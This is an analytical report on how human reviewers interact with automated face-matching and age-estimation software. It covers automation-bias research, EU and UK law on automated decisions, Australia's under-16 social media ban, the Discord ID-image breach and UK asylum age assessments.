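Automation bias gets stronger when the task is harder. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people followed the algorithm more when one of the faces was masked. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found the same for people in a hurry. Software also gets blurred or partly hidden faces wrong most often, so reviewers rely on it most for the images where it is most likely to be wrong.

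### Why a team can do worse than its software

Fysh and Bindemann invented their labels, whereas Carragher and Hancock (2023) used answers from a real face recognition system. They found that people were more accurate with the system's answers than alone, but still less accurate than the system would have been by itself.

*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* came closer to real conditions by using a real algorithm and including mismatches in only 10% of pairs. The algorithm got every pair right, so participants could have scored 100% by always agreeing with it, but none did.

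A simple calculation shows why this happens so easily. A reviewer who checks every decision improves on the software only if:

software's error rate × share of its errors that the reviewer corrects > software's success rate × share of its correct answers that the reviewer overturns

If the software is right 98% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its mistakes, she fixes one case in 100. She does more harm than good if she also overturns more than about 1% of the correct answers. The students in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment overturned 15% of the correct "same" labels and 30% of the correct "different" labels. With reviewers like these, a service would do better to refer only the cases the software is likely to get wrong.

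The pattern extends beyond faces. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people and AI together did not beat whichever of the two was better alone. An average over such different tasks can't predict the result for a particular identity check, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that adding a person must help.

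*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) argues that this result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Its reanalysis found somewhat better teamwork in studies that told participants whether they had been right. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with better teamwork when participants also got this feedback and worse teamwork when they didn't. These comparisons are between studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

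Mistakes in these face-matching experiments could not admit a real impostor or get an innocent person arrested. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but they might also make people afraid to overrule the software. Many of the participants were students. This is a minor limitation when applying the results to ordinary staff, because the Australian passport officers did no better than students. It is a bigger limitation for forensic examiners, who may be better at resisting a wrong answer.

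### Which changes help

The best-supported change is to average independent judgements. Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings from their 20 pairs across reviewers. The typical examiner scored 0.93 alone, while the typical group of four scored a perfect 1. Three super-recognisers together also reached 1, up from 0.83 for one. Averaging doesn't fully compensate for weak reviewers, though, as ten students together scored only 0.88.

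One examiner combined with the best algorithm also reached 1, which was better than two examiners together. The researchers converted the algorithm's score to the same scale as the human ratings and averaged the two. For example, if an examiner rated a pair −1 and the algorithm's converted score was +3, the result was +1. Two people are more likely to misjudge the same pairs than a person and an algorithm are.

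The combination may still make mistakes, despite its perfect score on 20 pairs. The score measures only how well the ratings put the pairs in order, so a service can't use it to decide where to set the threshold. The algorithm also has to be good, since adding the 2015 algorithm to an examiner's rating made no improvement.

Averaging works only if the reviewer hasn't seen the software's answer, which is a good reason to record the reviewer's judgement first. In the 2025 experiment on time pressure, participants gave an initial answer, saw the algorithm's answer and then gave a final one. Those in a hurry still moved toward the algorithm's answer, so judging first doesn't prevent automation bias if reviewers can change their minds. How much judging first improves the final decision is uncertain. But recording both answers lets a manager see how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing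 the software's answer and whether the changes were for the better, which final decisions alone don't show.

Selecting able reviewers makes a large difference. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) reported that seven super-recognisers were right on 76% of the lists in the Australian candidate-list test, compared with 69% for examiners and 46% for students. The super-recogniser and examiner groups were too small to show which was better, but both did far better than the students. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) found that the people who did best with the software's help tended to be those who were already good without it.

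An employer should choose a test that resembles the job. In Sydney, officers' scores on the standard face-matching test predicted how well they rejected wrong photographs at their desks, but not how well they accepted correct ones. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023) used photographs taken years apart and included lookalikes picked out by facial recognition software. These images are much closer to what a police operator sees than two studio portraits taken on the same day.

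Training has a weaker record. Nearly all of the Sydney officers had taken a short course on comparing faces part by part, but they did no better than students. Examiners get much more training, but they may also have been better to begin with, or have learned from working alongside other specialists. White and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. They regard training with feedback as promising, although the gains so far are modest.

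Feedback can also make reviewers too willing to trust the software. In Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment, students received feedback on trials where every label that gave an answer was right, and they learned to agree with the labels. Reviewers need feedback on cases the software got wrong.

*Face matching in a long task* (2015) found that neither enforced rest nor moving to another desk kept people's accuracy from falling as they matched faces over a long session.

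Planting known mismatches in the queue provides feedback and a measure of performance. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the passport office's candidate lists, because real fraud is too rare to show how often staff miss it. If a service plants 100 impostors and reviewers pass 14 of them, their true error rate on impostors is probably between about 9% and 22%. That range is narrow enough to tell whether the reviewers are close to the point where review starts to lose money.

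Planted cases are less likely to prevent the misses that occur because impostors are rare. Suppose a queue of 1,000 applications contains two or three impostors. The service would have to add about 108 planted impostors to bring their share up to 10%, and at that level Papesh and Goldinger's volunteers still missed nearly half of them. To reach 50%, the service would have to roughly double the reviewers' workload.

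### What a reviewer can add to better software

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) describes the best face-matching systems as better than people and nearly perfect in ideal conditions. An ordinary employee who rechecks such a system's comparison of two clear photographs will seldom improve the result. Reviewers are useful when conditions are not ideal or when they can consider evidence outside the photographs.

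Operators don't need any special skill with faces to catch some of the software's mistakes, but they do need time to look. For example, Fysh and Bindemann cite reports that British passport gates had let men through as women. Operators may have to watch up to seven gates at once, and people get worse at matching faces when they have more than one person to check.

Howard and colleagues list other things people can do, such as noticing suspicious behaviour, ruling out a match because of other information, or deciding that the software shouldn't have been used on a particular picture. Experiments with pairs of faces can't measure these abilities, because participants see only the faces.

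Specialists are still useful for difficult comparisons. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage*, tested 61 examiners and 39 professional teams on pairs of faces, one of them masked, and both groups did better than people without their training. But such comparisons can take an examiner days or weeks, so a service that checks a million applicants could send specialists only a small fraction of its cases.

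## What laws and standards require of human review

Under the main European and British laws on automated decisions, human review counts only if the reviewer had the information and authority to change the outcome. These laws set no minimum accuracy for reviewers, so review by a passport officer who accepts one lookalike in seven could count. Review by a much better judge of faces would not count if managers never let her overrule the software.

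### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have a legal effect on someone or affect them to a similar degree. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person must be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

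An identity service can therefore comply either by having a person take a real part in every decision, so that Article 22 doesn't apply, or by relying on one of the exceptions and providing a reviewer for people who ask. The second option needs far fewer reviewers. If the service in the earlier example refused all 10,890 people it flagged and one in ten asked for a review, reviewers would have about 1,090 cases.

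An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another company and calling it advice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score but kept secret how it weighted the factors, and said its customers made the decisions.

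The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody would have to explain the result, because the agency could say that it had made no decision and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The court also held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a general prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

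The ruling was about credit, but by analogy it may matter for age checks. If a website automatically follows its age verification provider's yes or no, the provider's answer could count as the decision, as long as being turned away affects the user seriously enough.

It is also unclear how strongly an organisation must rely on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The court didn't set a percentage. A high rate of agreement is weak evidence that a reviewer does nothing, because if the software is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 99% of cases. Planting errors would help distinguish a reviewer who checks the cases from one who never looks.

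Companies that break Article 22 can face large fines. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers who had low customer ratings or whom its software flagged for suspected fraud, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). The fine was almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and Uber has appealed.

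### The UK's test of "meaningful human involvement"

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Leiu (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a shift "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

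A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations have more freedom than before to make significant decisions this way, but they must tell people about each decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which includes biometric data that an organisation uses to identify someone. A solely automated decision that relies on such data needs the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with either a contract or a legal basis. This rule would normally cover one-to-one face verification, but probably not facial age estimation unless the software also establishes who the person is. An applicant could therefore have more protection when software compares her face with her passport than when it estimates her age.

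The ICO has explained how it interprets "meaningful" in draft guidance from March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
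- consider the relevant data behind the decision

The reviewer should do this for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, and a person's work in designing the software doesn't count. A service that sends 1% of its cases to a reviewer still makes fully automated decisions in the other 99%. That may be legal, and the referral rule may even recommend it, but if the decisions are significant, the service must give the people in those cases the legal safeguards.

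The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which someone can request afterwards. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), it asks organisations to give whoever reviews a decision on request all the data the software used, along with anything new the person affected provides. Organisations must respond to a request within a month, or three months if it is complex. They should track how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the software.

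This is difficult for a service that deletes each selfie as soon as it has an age estimate. The service could ask for a passport instead, but it could not find out why the software made the mistake.

These requirements apply only to significant decisions. The ICO's examples are refusing someone a benefit and freezing their bank account. An adult who has to upload a licence before watching a film probably isn't significantly affected, but a 19-year-old who loses the account she earns her living from probably is. If an organisation can't tell which users would be significantly affected, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

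Similar rules apply to the police, but only for decisions with an adverse effect. A force may withhold the usual rights to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful involvement, as soon as practicable. A suspect could therefore get a human review without being told that the original decision was automated.

The test is easier to pass for the intelligence services, because a decision is automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. An official who could have intervened but never looked at the case might be enough to satisfy the test.

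The ICO's guidance isn't final, and its interpretation could change. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the ICO's statutory code on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Courts will have to take the finished code into account, which isn't required for ordinary guidance, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The government can also make regulations defining what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

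### Two people for some face searches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its results, overrule it and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much. Students whom researchers told to ignore a program's answers still followed them to some extent.

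Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the text reproduced by Blue Note Logic, a compliance software supplier.

The benefit of a second check depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose the software suggests 100 wrong people, and each reviewer alone would wrongly confirm 30 of them. If the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only nine. If the second reviewer always copied the first, they would confirm all 30. The recitals, which explain the Act's aims, allow the system's operator to be one of the two reviewers and suggest that logging both checks may be enough. A force that wants the full benefit should hide the first reviewer's answer from the second.

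Requiring two reviewers to confirm a match also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches and their errors are unrelated, the pair will reject 19%. For police, this may be a reasonable trade-off for fewer wrongful arrests.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are some of the uses where a false match does the most harm. A police force can't waive the check on its own. Article 26 also bars police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the result of a search of recorded images. That rule would apply even where national law required only one reviewer, though it doesn't specify how much corroboration police need.

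The two-person check covers only systems that identify people without their active involvement, as defined in the European Commission's *Recital 17*. It does not cover one-to-one verification. The table applies the definition to examples from the European Commission's *Biometrics* page.

| Use of the software | Does the two-person check apply? |
|---|---|
| Identifying a burglary suspect from a private CCTV camera | Yes, unless EU or national law exempts the police |
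| Searching for an offender in stadium footage after an incident | Yes, with the same possible exemption for police |
| Checking people against a list of banned fans as they step up to a camera at the gate | No |
| Confirming a customer's identity when they log in to a bank account | No |
| Estimating a customer's age before selling them tobacco | No |

Although the software in the banned-fans example searches a list of many people and can produce a false match, the two-reviewer rule does not apply because visitors knowingly step in front of the camera. By the same reasoning, an identity service that searches for duplicate accounts would probably not need two reviewers, since its applicants submit their own photos. NIST requires only one person to confirm those matches.

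An AI system can still be classified as high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) would exempt some software that only prepares a case, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions, but not software that makes a specific recommendation about the case. A supplier of police search software therefore couldn't rely on this exemption just because an operator makes the final choice.

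These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in this category, which include biometrics, law enforcement and asylum (Arthur Cox, *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*). The two-person check does not yet bind police in the EU, although data protection law already applies to them.

### Whether the AI Act covers age estimation

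The AI Act's high-risk rules probably don't cover ordinary facial age estimation. They cover software that sorts people by sensitive or protected characteristics, such as ethnic origin, and the Commission doesn't count age as one. Its list of excluded uses includes age checks for harmful content, online betting, loans and vending machines. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reads the Commission's draft guidelines the same way.

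The guidelines are not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. But the exclusion follows from the wording of the Act, so the final version is unlikely to reverse it.

The same software could become high-risk at a border. The Commission treats a camera that only infers travellers' age and sex as outside the biometric rules, but says it could be high-risk if officials use the results to assess the risk a traveller poses. The Act also covers systems that help officials examine asylum applications, and eu-LISA (2024), the agency that runs the EU's border databases, includes them in its summary of high-risk uses. Age-estimation software could fall into this category if its estimate affected the outcome of a claim. Even then, the two-person check would not apply, because estimating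 age doesn't identify anyone.

The AI Act does not bind the UK Home Office, so its planned use of age estimation in asylum cases will depend on British law.

### Complaints and appeals in age checks

Age-check laws give adults who are wrongly turned away other methods and ways to complain, but seldom a right to a human reviewer.

In the UK, the Online Safety Act requires services that host users' content and are likely to attract children to accept complaints from people who can't see content because an age check got their age wrong. The complaints procedure must be easy to use and lead to appropriate action. The Act doesn't require a person to decide these complaints, so a service could probably resolve many of them by having software check a passport the user uploads. Sites that publish only their own pornography fall under a different part of the Act, which requires effective age checks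 but has no matching complaints duty.

Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, accepts several methods, including facial age estimation, matching a selfie to photo ID, and confirmation from a bank or mobile network. An adult without photo ID, a bank account or a mobile contract may fail all of these checks, and a human reviewer could then help more than another automated method.

In Australia, social media platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts. They may not make government ID or an accredited digital identity the only way to prove age. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, expects platforms to let people challenge a wrong decision, but the legislation itself does not mention a human reviewer.

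The rules that New York's attorney general proposed in September 2025, which include the tiered error limits, would similarly require platforms to offer at least one method other than government ID. State law requires platforms to delete the evidence as soon as they have tried to determine someone's age, unless they need it to meet other legal duties. Someone who appeals will therefore usually have to provide evidence again.

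In the UK and the EU, data protection law may entitle someone to human intervention if losing an account significantly affects them, even though the age-check law doesn't mention it. A second automated check doesn't satisfy that right, but it may make the right unnecessary, because a user who gets her account back by submitting a passport no longer has a decision to contest.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the first part of a standard on age assurance, ISO/IEC 27566-1, in December 2025. It provides a common framework for describing age assurance systems, including how well they work and how they protect privacy. The bodies planned further parts on implementing and comparing systems. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, so a company that follows it does not necessarily give users a right to human review.

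### An applicant with no passport and a failed face match

NIST's 2025 identity-proofing guideline, SP 800-63A-4, is more specific about what staff should do when the usual process fails. It applies to identity services for US federal agencies, and other organizations can adopt it.

Suppose a woman needs an online account to claim a federal benefit. She has no passport, and her driving licence is nine years old. Medical treatment has changed her face since then, and the software fails to match her selfie to the licence.

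People without a passport may still be able to prove their identity under NIST's guidelines, which rank evidence by strength. At the middle of the three assurance levels, a driving licence plus a weaker item, such as a bank or phone account, can be enough. The service checks that both are genuine and that the details agree with reliable records.

After the failed match, the service has not yet shown that the licence is hers. It can let her retake the selfie in better light. If that fails too, NIST allows methods that don't depend on automated face comparison. A proofing agent could compare her with the portrait by eye, or the service could post a code to an address it has confirmed and ask her to enter it. Her changed face doesn't affect the code, but someone else in her household could intercept the letter.

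If she has also moved recently, both methods may fail. She then needs a trusted referee, who has more discretion than a proofing agent to depart from the standard process. The referee might hold a video call, ask about the treatment and look at a more recent work badge. Someone who knows her, called an applicant reference, could also vouch for her identity or circumstances. The service must first check the reference's identity to at least the same level of assurance as hers.

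The referee still has to consider fraud, because an impostor with a stolen licence could tell the same story about medical treatment. The referee therefore needs some evidence that an impostor would struggle to produce. The service must train its referees for these decisions, put their procedures in writing and record when it uses them.

If the referee refuses her, or the service has no referee to offer, she can use the complaint process that NIST requires. The service has to assess whether that process works. NIST also expects human support staff to be able to override automated results when handling complaints. These measures don't guarantee her an account, and the benefits agency may need to let her apply in person or by post.

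### Testing the word "meaningful"

A reviewer may have full authority to refuse a match but see only "similarity 0.91, match" and an approve button, with neither of the photographs. She then has no basis for refusing except the threshold the software has already applied. Her review would fail the ICO's draft test because she can't consider the data behind the decision, so the decision would count as solely automated even with her name on it.

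Showing the reviewer the two photographs would be a large improvement, and adding the document checks and the applicant's explanation would be better still. The European Commission similarly wants, in its draft guidelines, software that checks past human decisions for inconsistencies to give information about each discrepancy as well as flag it, so that the reviewer can weigh it with the original evidence.

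A reviewer who gets 20 seconds a case is harder to classify, because neither the GDPR nor the ICO's draft guidance sets a minimum time. At that pace, one person could review 180 cases an hour, and the 10,890 flagged applications would take about 61 hours instead of 908. Twenty seconds may be enough to notice that the software has compared the wrong face in a group photograph, but it is probably not enough to compare two similar strangers, read a letter about a name change and check an account's history. In the Australian candidate-list experiment, passport staff who had 18 seconds to examine eight faces were right less than half the time.

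The organisation would need to show that its reviewers really assess the cases. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's earlier advice that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't demonstrate a genuine assessment. The organisation could test its reviewers by planting wrong answers in the queue while they work at their normal pace. If they caught most of the errors, 20 seconds per case would be defensible for that task. A policy document describing the review as meaningful would not help much if they caught almost none.

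The last reviewer has both photographs and ten minutes to compare them. She can write "these are different people" in the file but cannot stop the refusal, so her review is not meaningful under the ICO's draft test, however accurate she is. European regulators have also required a reviewer with the "authority and capability to change the decision", in guidance that the ICO quoted in 2019.

She could still contribute to a lawful review if a manager with the power to change the decision considered her note before the refusal took effect. The manager would then be the reviewer who has to pass the test, and would need to read the evidence, not just countersign the software's result.

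## Age checks in use: online platforms and asylum cases

Online platforms and immigration officers both have to judge people's ages, often without a document. Platforms publish how many accounts they remove but rarely how many of those removals were wrong. The UK Home Office does count some of the children its officers mistook for adults, but the percentage is easy to misread.

### Australia's under-16 account ban

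Before the ban began, the Australian government sponsored a trial of more than 60 age-checking technologies. The trial's 2025 report concluded that age checks could work effectively and privately, but that no single method suited every service. It found facial age estimation useful for confirming that someone is well above or below an age limit. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), an update from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, adds that errors are more common among children close to 16, the ban's age limit.

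By mid-December 2025, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, and by early March 2026 they had blocked over 300,000 more. The platforms reported these numbers in response to legally enforceable notices. The totals count accounts, so a child with four accounts is counted four times, and they include some accounts that were no longer in use. eSafety warns against using the totals to judge whether a platform complies with the law.

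Neither total shows how many of the accounts belonged to people aged 16 or over. eSafety received more than 760 submissions and enquiries in the first three months. Some were about wrongly blocked users, but eSafety concluded that the problem did not appear to be widespread. The submissions are weak evidence for this, because a 19-year-old who loses an account would probably complain to the platform and may never hear of the regulator's form. Still, wrong removals may well have been uncommon at first if platforms began with users who had themselves given an age under 16.

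Most complaints were about platforms making the opposite mistake and letting children keep or regain accounts. Parents told eSafety that platforms did nothing when they reported these accounts.

Surveys also suggest that the checks miss many children. In early 2026, eSafety asked 898 parents about their children aged 8 to 15, and the share with an account had fallen from 49.7% to 31.3%. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), based on a survey of children and parents three months after the ban began, found a smaller fall among 10-to-15-year-olds, from 52.4% to 42.1%. The gap may be partly because the surveys covered different ages, and partly because parents don't know about some accounts. In the second survey, the share of parents unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

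Children who still had accounts could give more than one reason why. Half (50.2%) said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over, and 18.2% said the platform had estimated their age wrongly. Better software and better reviewers would directly help only with the last group, because the platform first has to carry out a check on the others.

### Second chances and reports from parents

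Letting users correct a mistaken age can also let children in. At least one platform invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check, in case they had entered the wrong age. Suppose 1,000 of these users take the check and 50 of them are really 16 or over. If it passes 90% of the older users and 10% of the children, 45 older users and 95 children keep their accounts. Although the check is fairly accurate, most of the accounts kept belong to children because nearly everyone who takes it is a child.

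Repeated attempts make this worse. eSafety found that some platforms allowed ten or more tries at the same check, although suppliers generally recommend no more than five. Rintoul, in *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban*, reports that one app allowed 24 a day. If a 15-year-old has a 10% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is:

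1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41% after five attempts

1 − 0.9^24 ≈ 92% after 24 attempts

The true figures would probably be lower, because real attempts all use the same face and so are not independent. But a user can change the lighting, angle or expression until one estimate is high enough. eSafety wants platforms to require a stronger method, such as a bank or ID check, when they have reason to doubt an earlier result.

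Human review has also let children keep their accounts. On some platforms, a moderator who receives a report searches the account for signs that its owner is under 16 and leaves it open if there are none. A 14-year-old who never mentions school or a birthday would pass. The moderator has the authority to act but lacks useful evidence, which an age check could provide. eSafety prefers the approach of platforms that ask for an age check after receiving a report.

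Meta had removed more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by the end of June, and has added AI to its review of these reports (Meta, 2026). It claims that this is faster and more accurate than human review alone, but gives no error rates. If the AI relies on the same posts and profiles as the moderators, it will also struggle with children who reveal little about themselves. In November, Meta began using age ranges that Apple passes on from phones set up by parents, which gives it evidence from outside the account.

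Courts may decide how much checking the law requires. The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban* reports that the government expects eSafety to sue over Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Reddit and a libertarian group have asked the High Court to strike down the ban. The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says government* reports that at the November hearing, the government's lawyer said it was unclear whether the age-check technology was too weak or the platforms had failed to use it. The children's answers mainly suggest that the platforms had failed to use it. The hearing ended without a ruling.

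### How an adult can correct a wrong result

If a platform mistakes an adult for a child, the adult will usually have to go through another automated check before a person reviews the case. The table shows the process on four services, as the companies described it when they introduced these checks in 2025 and early 2026.

| Service | How the mistake can arise | How an adult can correct it | Where a person looks at the case |
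|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox | A face scan puts the user in too young an age group for chat | Show ID, or ask a parent with a linked account to change the age | A parent may, but no Roblox employee does on the main route |
| Discord | A face scan gives too low an age, or Discord bans the user as under 13 | Scan the face again or show ID; appeal a ban with a photo of ID | Customer service staff reviewed ID images in age appeals |
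| YouTube | Software infers from viewing habits and account history that the user is under 18 | Provide ID, a selfie or a credit card | Nobody on the main route |
| ChatGPT | Software infers from the account and its use that the user is under 18 | Provide a selfie or ID to Persona, an outside identity company | Nobody on the main route |

For most adults, a second automated check is probably better than human review. If YouTube's software classifies a 30-year-old as a teenager because she watches gaming videos, she can prove her age with a driving licence in a few minutes. A reviewer who had only her viewing history would have little reason to disagree with the software.

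The standard routes work less well for a 19-year-old with a young face, no credit card and no passport. He needs someone who can consider unusual evidence, such as a letter from his college, and these routes don't offer that. He might reach customer support, but an employee who can only send him back to the selfie page cannot correct the mistake.

Some platforms have a separate appeal form. eSafety's *Information from age-restricted platforms* links to one for users whose accounts Reddit has suspended because of their age. A form doesn't guarantee that a person will read the appeal, and Australians have no independent body to turn to if a platform rejects it. Michael West Media's *Aussie social media ban complaints lost in digital void* reports that Australia's telecommunications ombudsman has no power to resolve disputes with digital platforms. Complaints to the ombudsman about digital services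 rose by more than 28% in 2024 and by another 26% in the year to June 2025.

eSafety's published updates on the ban don't include the number of appeals or the share that succeeded. Roblox, Discord, Google and OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, likewise describe their routes without these figures, so outsiders can't tell how often the first decision was wrong or whether the second was any better.

A reversal rate alone would not show how often a platform wrongly restricts adults. Suppose a platform restricts 100,000 people, 2,000 appeal and 1,600 win. The platform has granted 80% of the appeals but reversed only 1.6% of its decisions. The true error rate could be much higher than 1.6%, because many adults may have given up or opened a new account. It could also be lower, if some of the successful appeals came from children. To estimate the error rate, the platform would have to ask a random sample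 of all restricted users, including those who never appealed, for strong evidence of age.

### The Discord breach

In October 2025, Discord announced that an attacker had broken into a customer service system that an outside company ran for it. The attacker stole information about people who had contacted Discord's support or safety teams, and tried to extort money from Discord. The stolen data included names, email addresses, IP addresses, messages to support staff and, in some cases, the last four digits of a payment card. According to Discord, it did not include passwords, full card numbers or users' ordinary conversations.

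The attackers also got photographs of passports and driving licences that people had submitted when appealing a decision about their age. Discord first called the number small, then said that about 70,000 users worldwide may have had ID photos exposed. The attackers claimed to have more than two million photos. Discord rejected that figure, calling it part of the extortion attempt, and said it would not pay.

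Discord named its contractor as 5CA and cut off its access to the support system. But 5CA denied that attackers had breached its own systems, and said it had not handled government IDs for Discord. The public accounts don't show which company's mistake let the attacker in, but in all of them the ID images were not part of the ordinary automated check.

The automated check had much stronger privacy protection than the appeal. Discord had told users in the UK and Australia that their video selfies would stay on their devices and that its age-check supplier would delete ID images after confirming their age group. Users who appealed to a person left an ID image in a support ticket. The people at greatest risk were those who had failed the automated check, many of them presumably adults trying to prove that it was wrong.

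### Keeping enough evidence to review a case

A reviewer can't check a document that the platform has already deleted, and an attacker can't steal it either. The number of images at risk depends on how long the platform keeps them:

images stored = appeals per day × days each image is kept

A platform that receives 1,000 appeals a day and keeps each image for 70 days holds 70,000 images. If it decides appeals within two days and then deletes the images, it holds at most 2,000. Faster review would then protect privacy and help the people waiting. An attacker who stays in the system for a month could still collect new images as they arrive, so the platform also needs to limit what staff can see and download.

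To settle an age appeal, reviewers need only the date of birth, the portrait and signs that the user's document is genuine, so the software could hide the address and document number. If a supplier has already checked that the document is genuine and belongs to the user, the reviewer may need only the date of birth.

Deleting images makes later audits harder. A platform could keep a short record of each decision, including the type of evidence and the reason, and store images for only a small random sample in a separate system. With 1,000 appeals a day, a 1% sample kept for 70 days would contain 700 images. This is enough to estimate how often reviewers make mistakes, and it exposes a hundredth as many images as keeping them all for the same period.

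The Australian trial found that some suppliers kept more personal data than necessary because they expected regulators or investigators to ask for it later. Regulators could prevent some of this by stating which records to keep and for how long. Otherwise, a cautious supplier may keep everything, and a breach would then harm people who only wanted to use a chat app. Fear of a breach may also stop adults from appealing, which would make a platform's error rate look lower than it is.

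### How the UK decides asylum seekers' ages

Many asylum seekers arrive in the UK without documents, and some don't know their exact age. If an immigration officer doubts that someone is under 18, the officer makes an initial age decision based on the person's appearance, demeanour and any other available information.

The policy is meant to favour the person claiming to be a child. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide to its plans for the technology, explains that two officers must independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" an age "significantly over 18" before the person is treated as an adult. Otherwise, the person is treated as a child for the time being and goes to a local authority, where social workers can carry out a fuller assessment. Lawyers call this "Merton-compliant", after a 2003 court case that set standards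 for it. Social workers at the border can also give their views, which the officers must consider, but the officers make the first decision.

Someone whom officers judge to be an adult has no right to appeal. Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, explains that the person can challenge the decision only through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Local authority social workers may reassess the person later, but by then the person may have spent weeks in adult accommodation or detention, and may have had an asylum interview without the responsible adult who would accompany a child.

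The UK Supreme Court upheld the policy in 2021, reasoning that people should deal with mistakes by challenging individual decisions, not the whole policy. This assumes that teenagers can find a lawyer when they have just arrived, are living among adults and may not speak English. Those who can't are also less likely to be counted in the figures on mistakes.

### What the 17% figure measures

Officers made 6,420 initial age decisions in the year to March 2026 and judged 43% of the people to be adults, according to LBC's *AI face-scanning tool to check age of asylum seekers*. Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation* reports that officers judged 1,885 people to be adults between July and December 2025. More than half of them went on to a full assessment. Social workers had found 326 of them to be children, and 377 cases were still pending.

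News reports usually quote 17% (326 of 1,885) as the share of adult decisions that social workers had so far overturned. Other calculations from the same numbers give very different results.

| What the calculation measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adult decisions overturned so far | 326 ÷ 1,885 | 17% |
| The same, if every pending case turns out to be a child | (326 + 377) ÷ 1,885 | 37% |
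| Completed reassessments that found a child | 326 ÷ (between 566 and 1,508) | 22% to 58% |

The last range is wide because "more than half" could mean anything from 943 people to nearly all 1,885. Subtracting the 377 pending cases leaves between 566 and 1,508 completed reassessments.

None of these results is the officers' true error rate. The 17% figure may be too low because it counts everyone without a completed reassessment as an adult, and some may be children. The share of completed reassessments that found a child may be too high, because social workers, charities and lawyers presumably focus on people who look young or have other evidence of their age. A sample examined by the immigration inspectorate shows how strong this selection may be. Of 29 people whom officers had judged to be adults and local authorities later assessed, 22 (76%) were children, according to Jha. This percentage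 excludes people whose cases never reached a local authority.

Social workers can also be wrong, because no test can establish an exact age. Their assessments are probably better than the officers', since they have more time and can ask about a young person's life, schooling and family. The 17% also leaves out adults whom officers wrongly treated as children, the mistake ministers talk about most.

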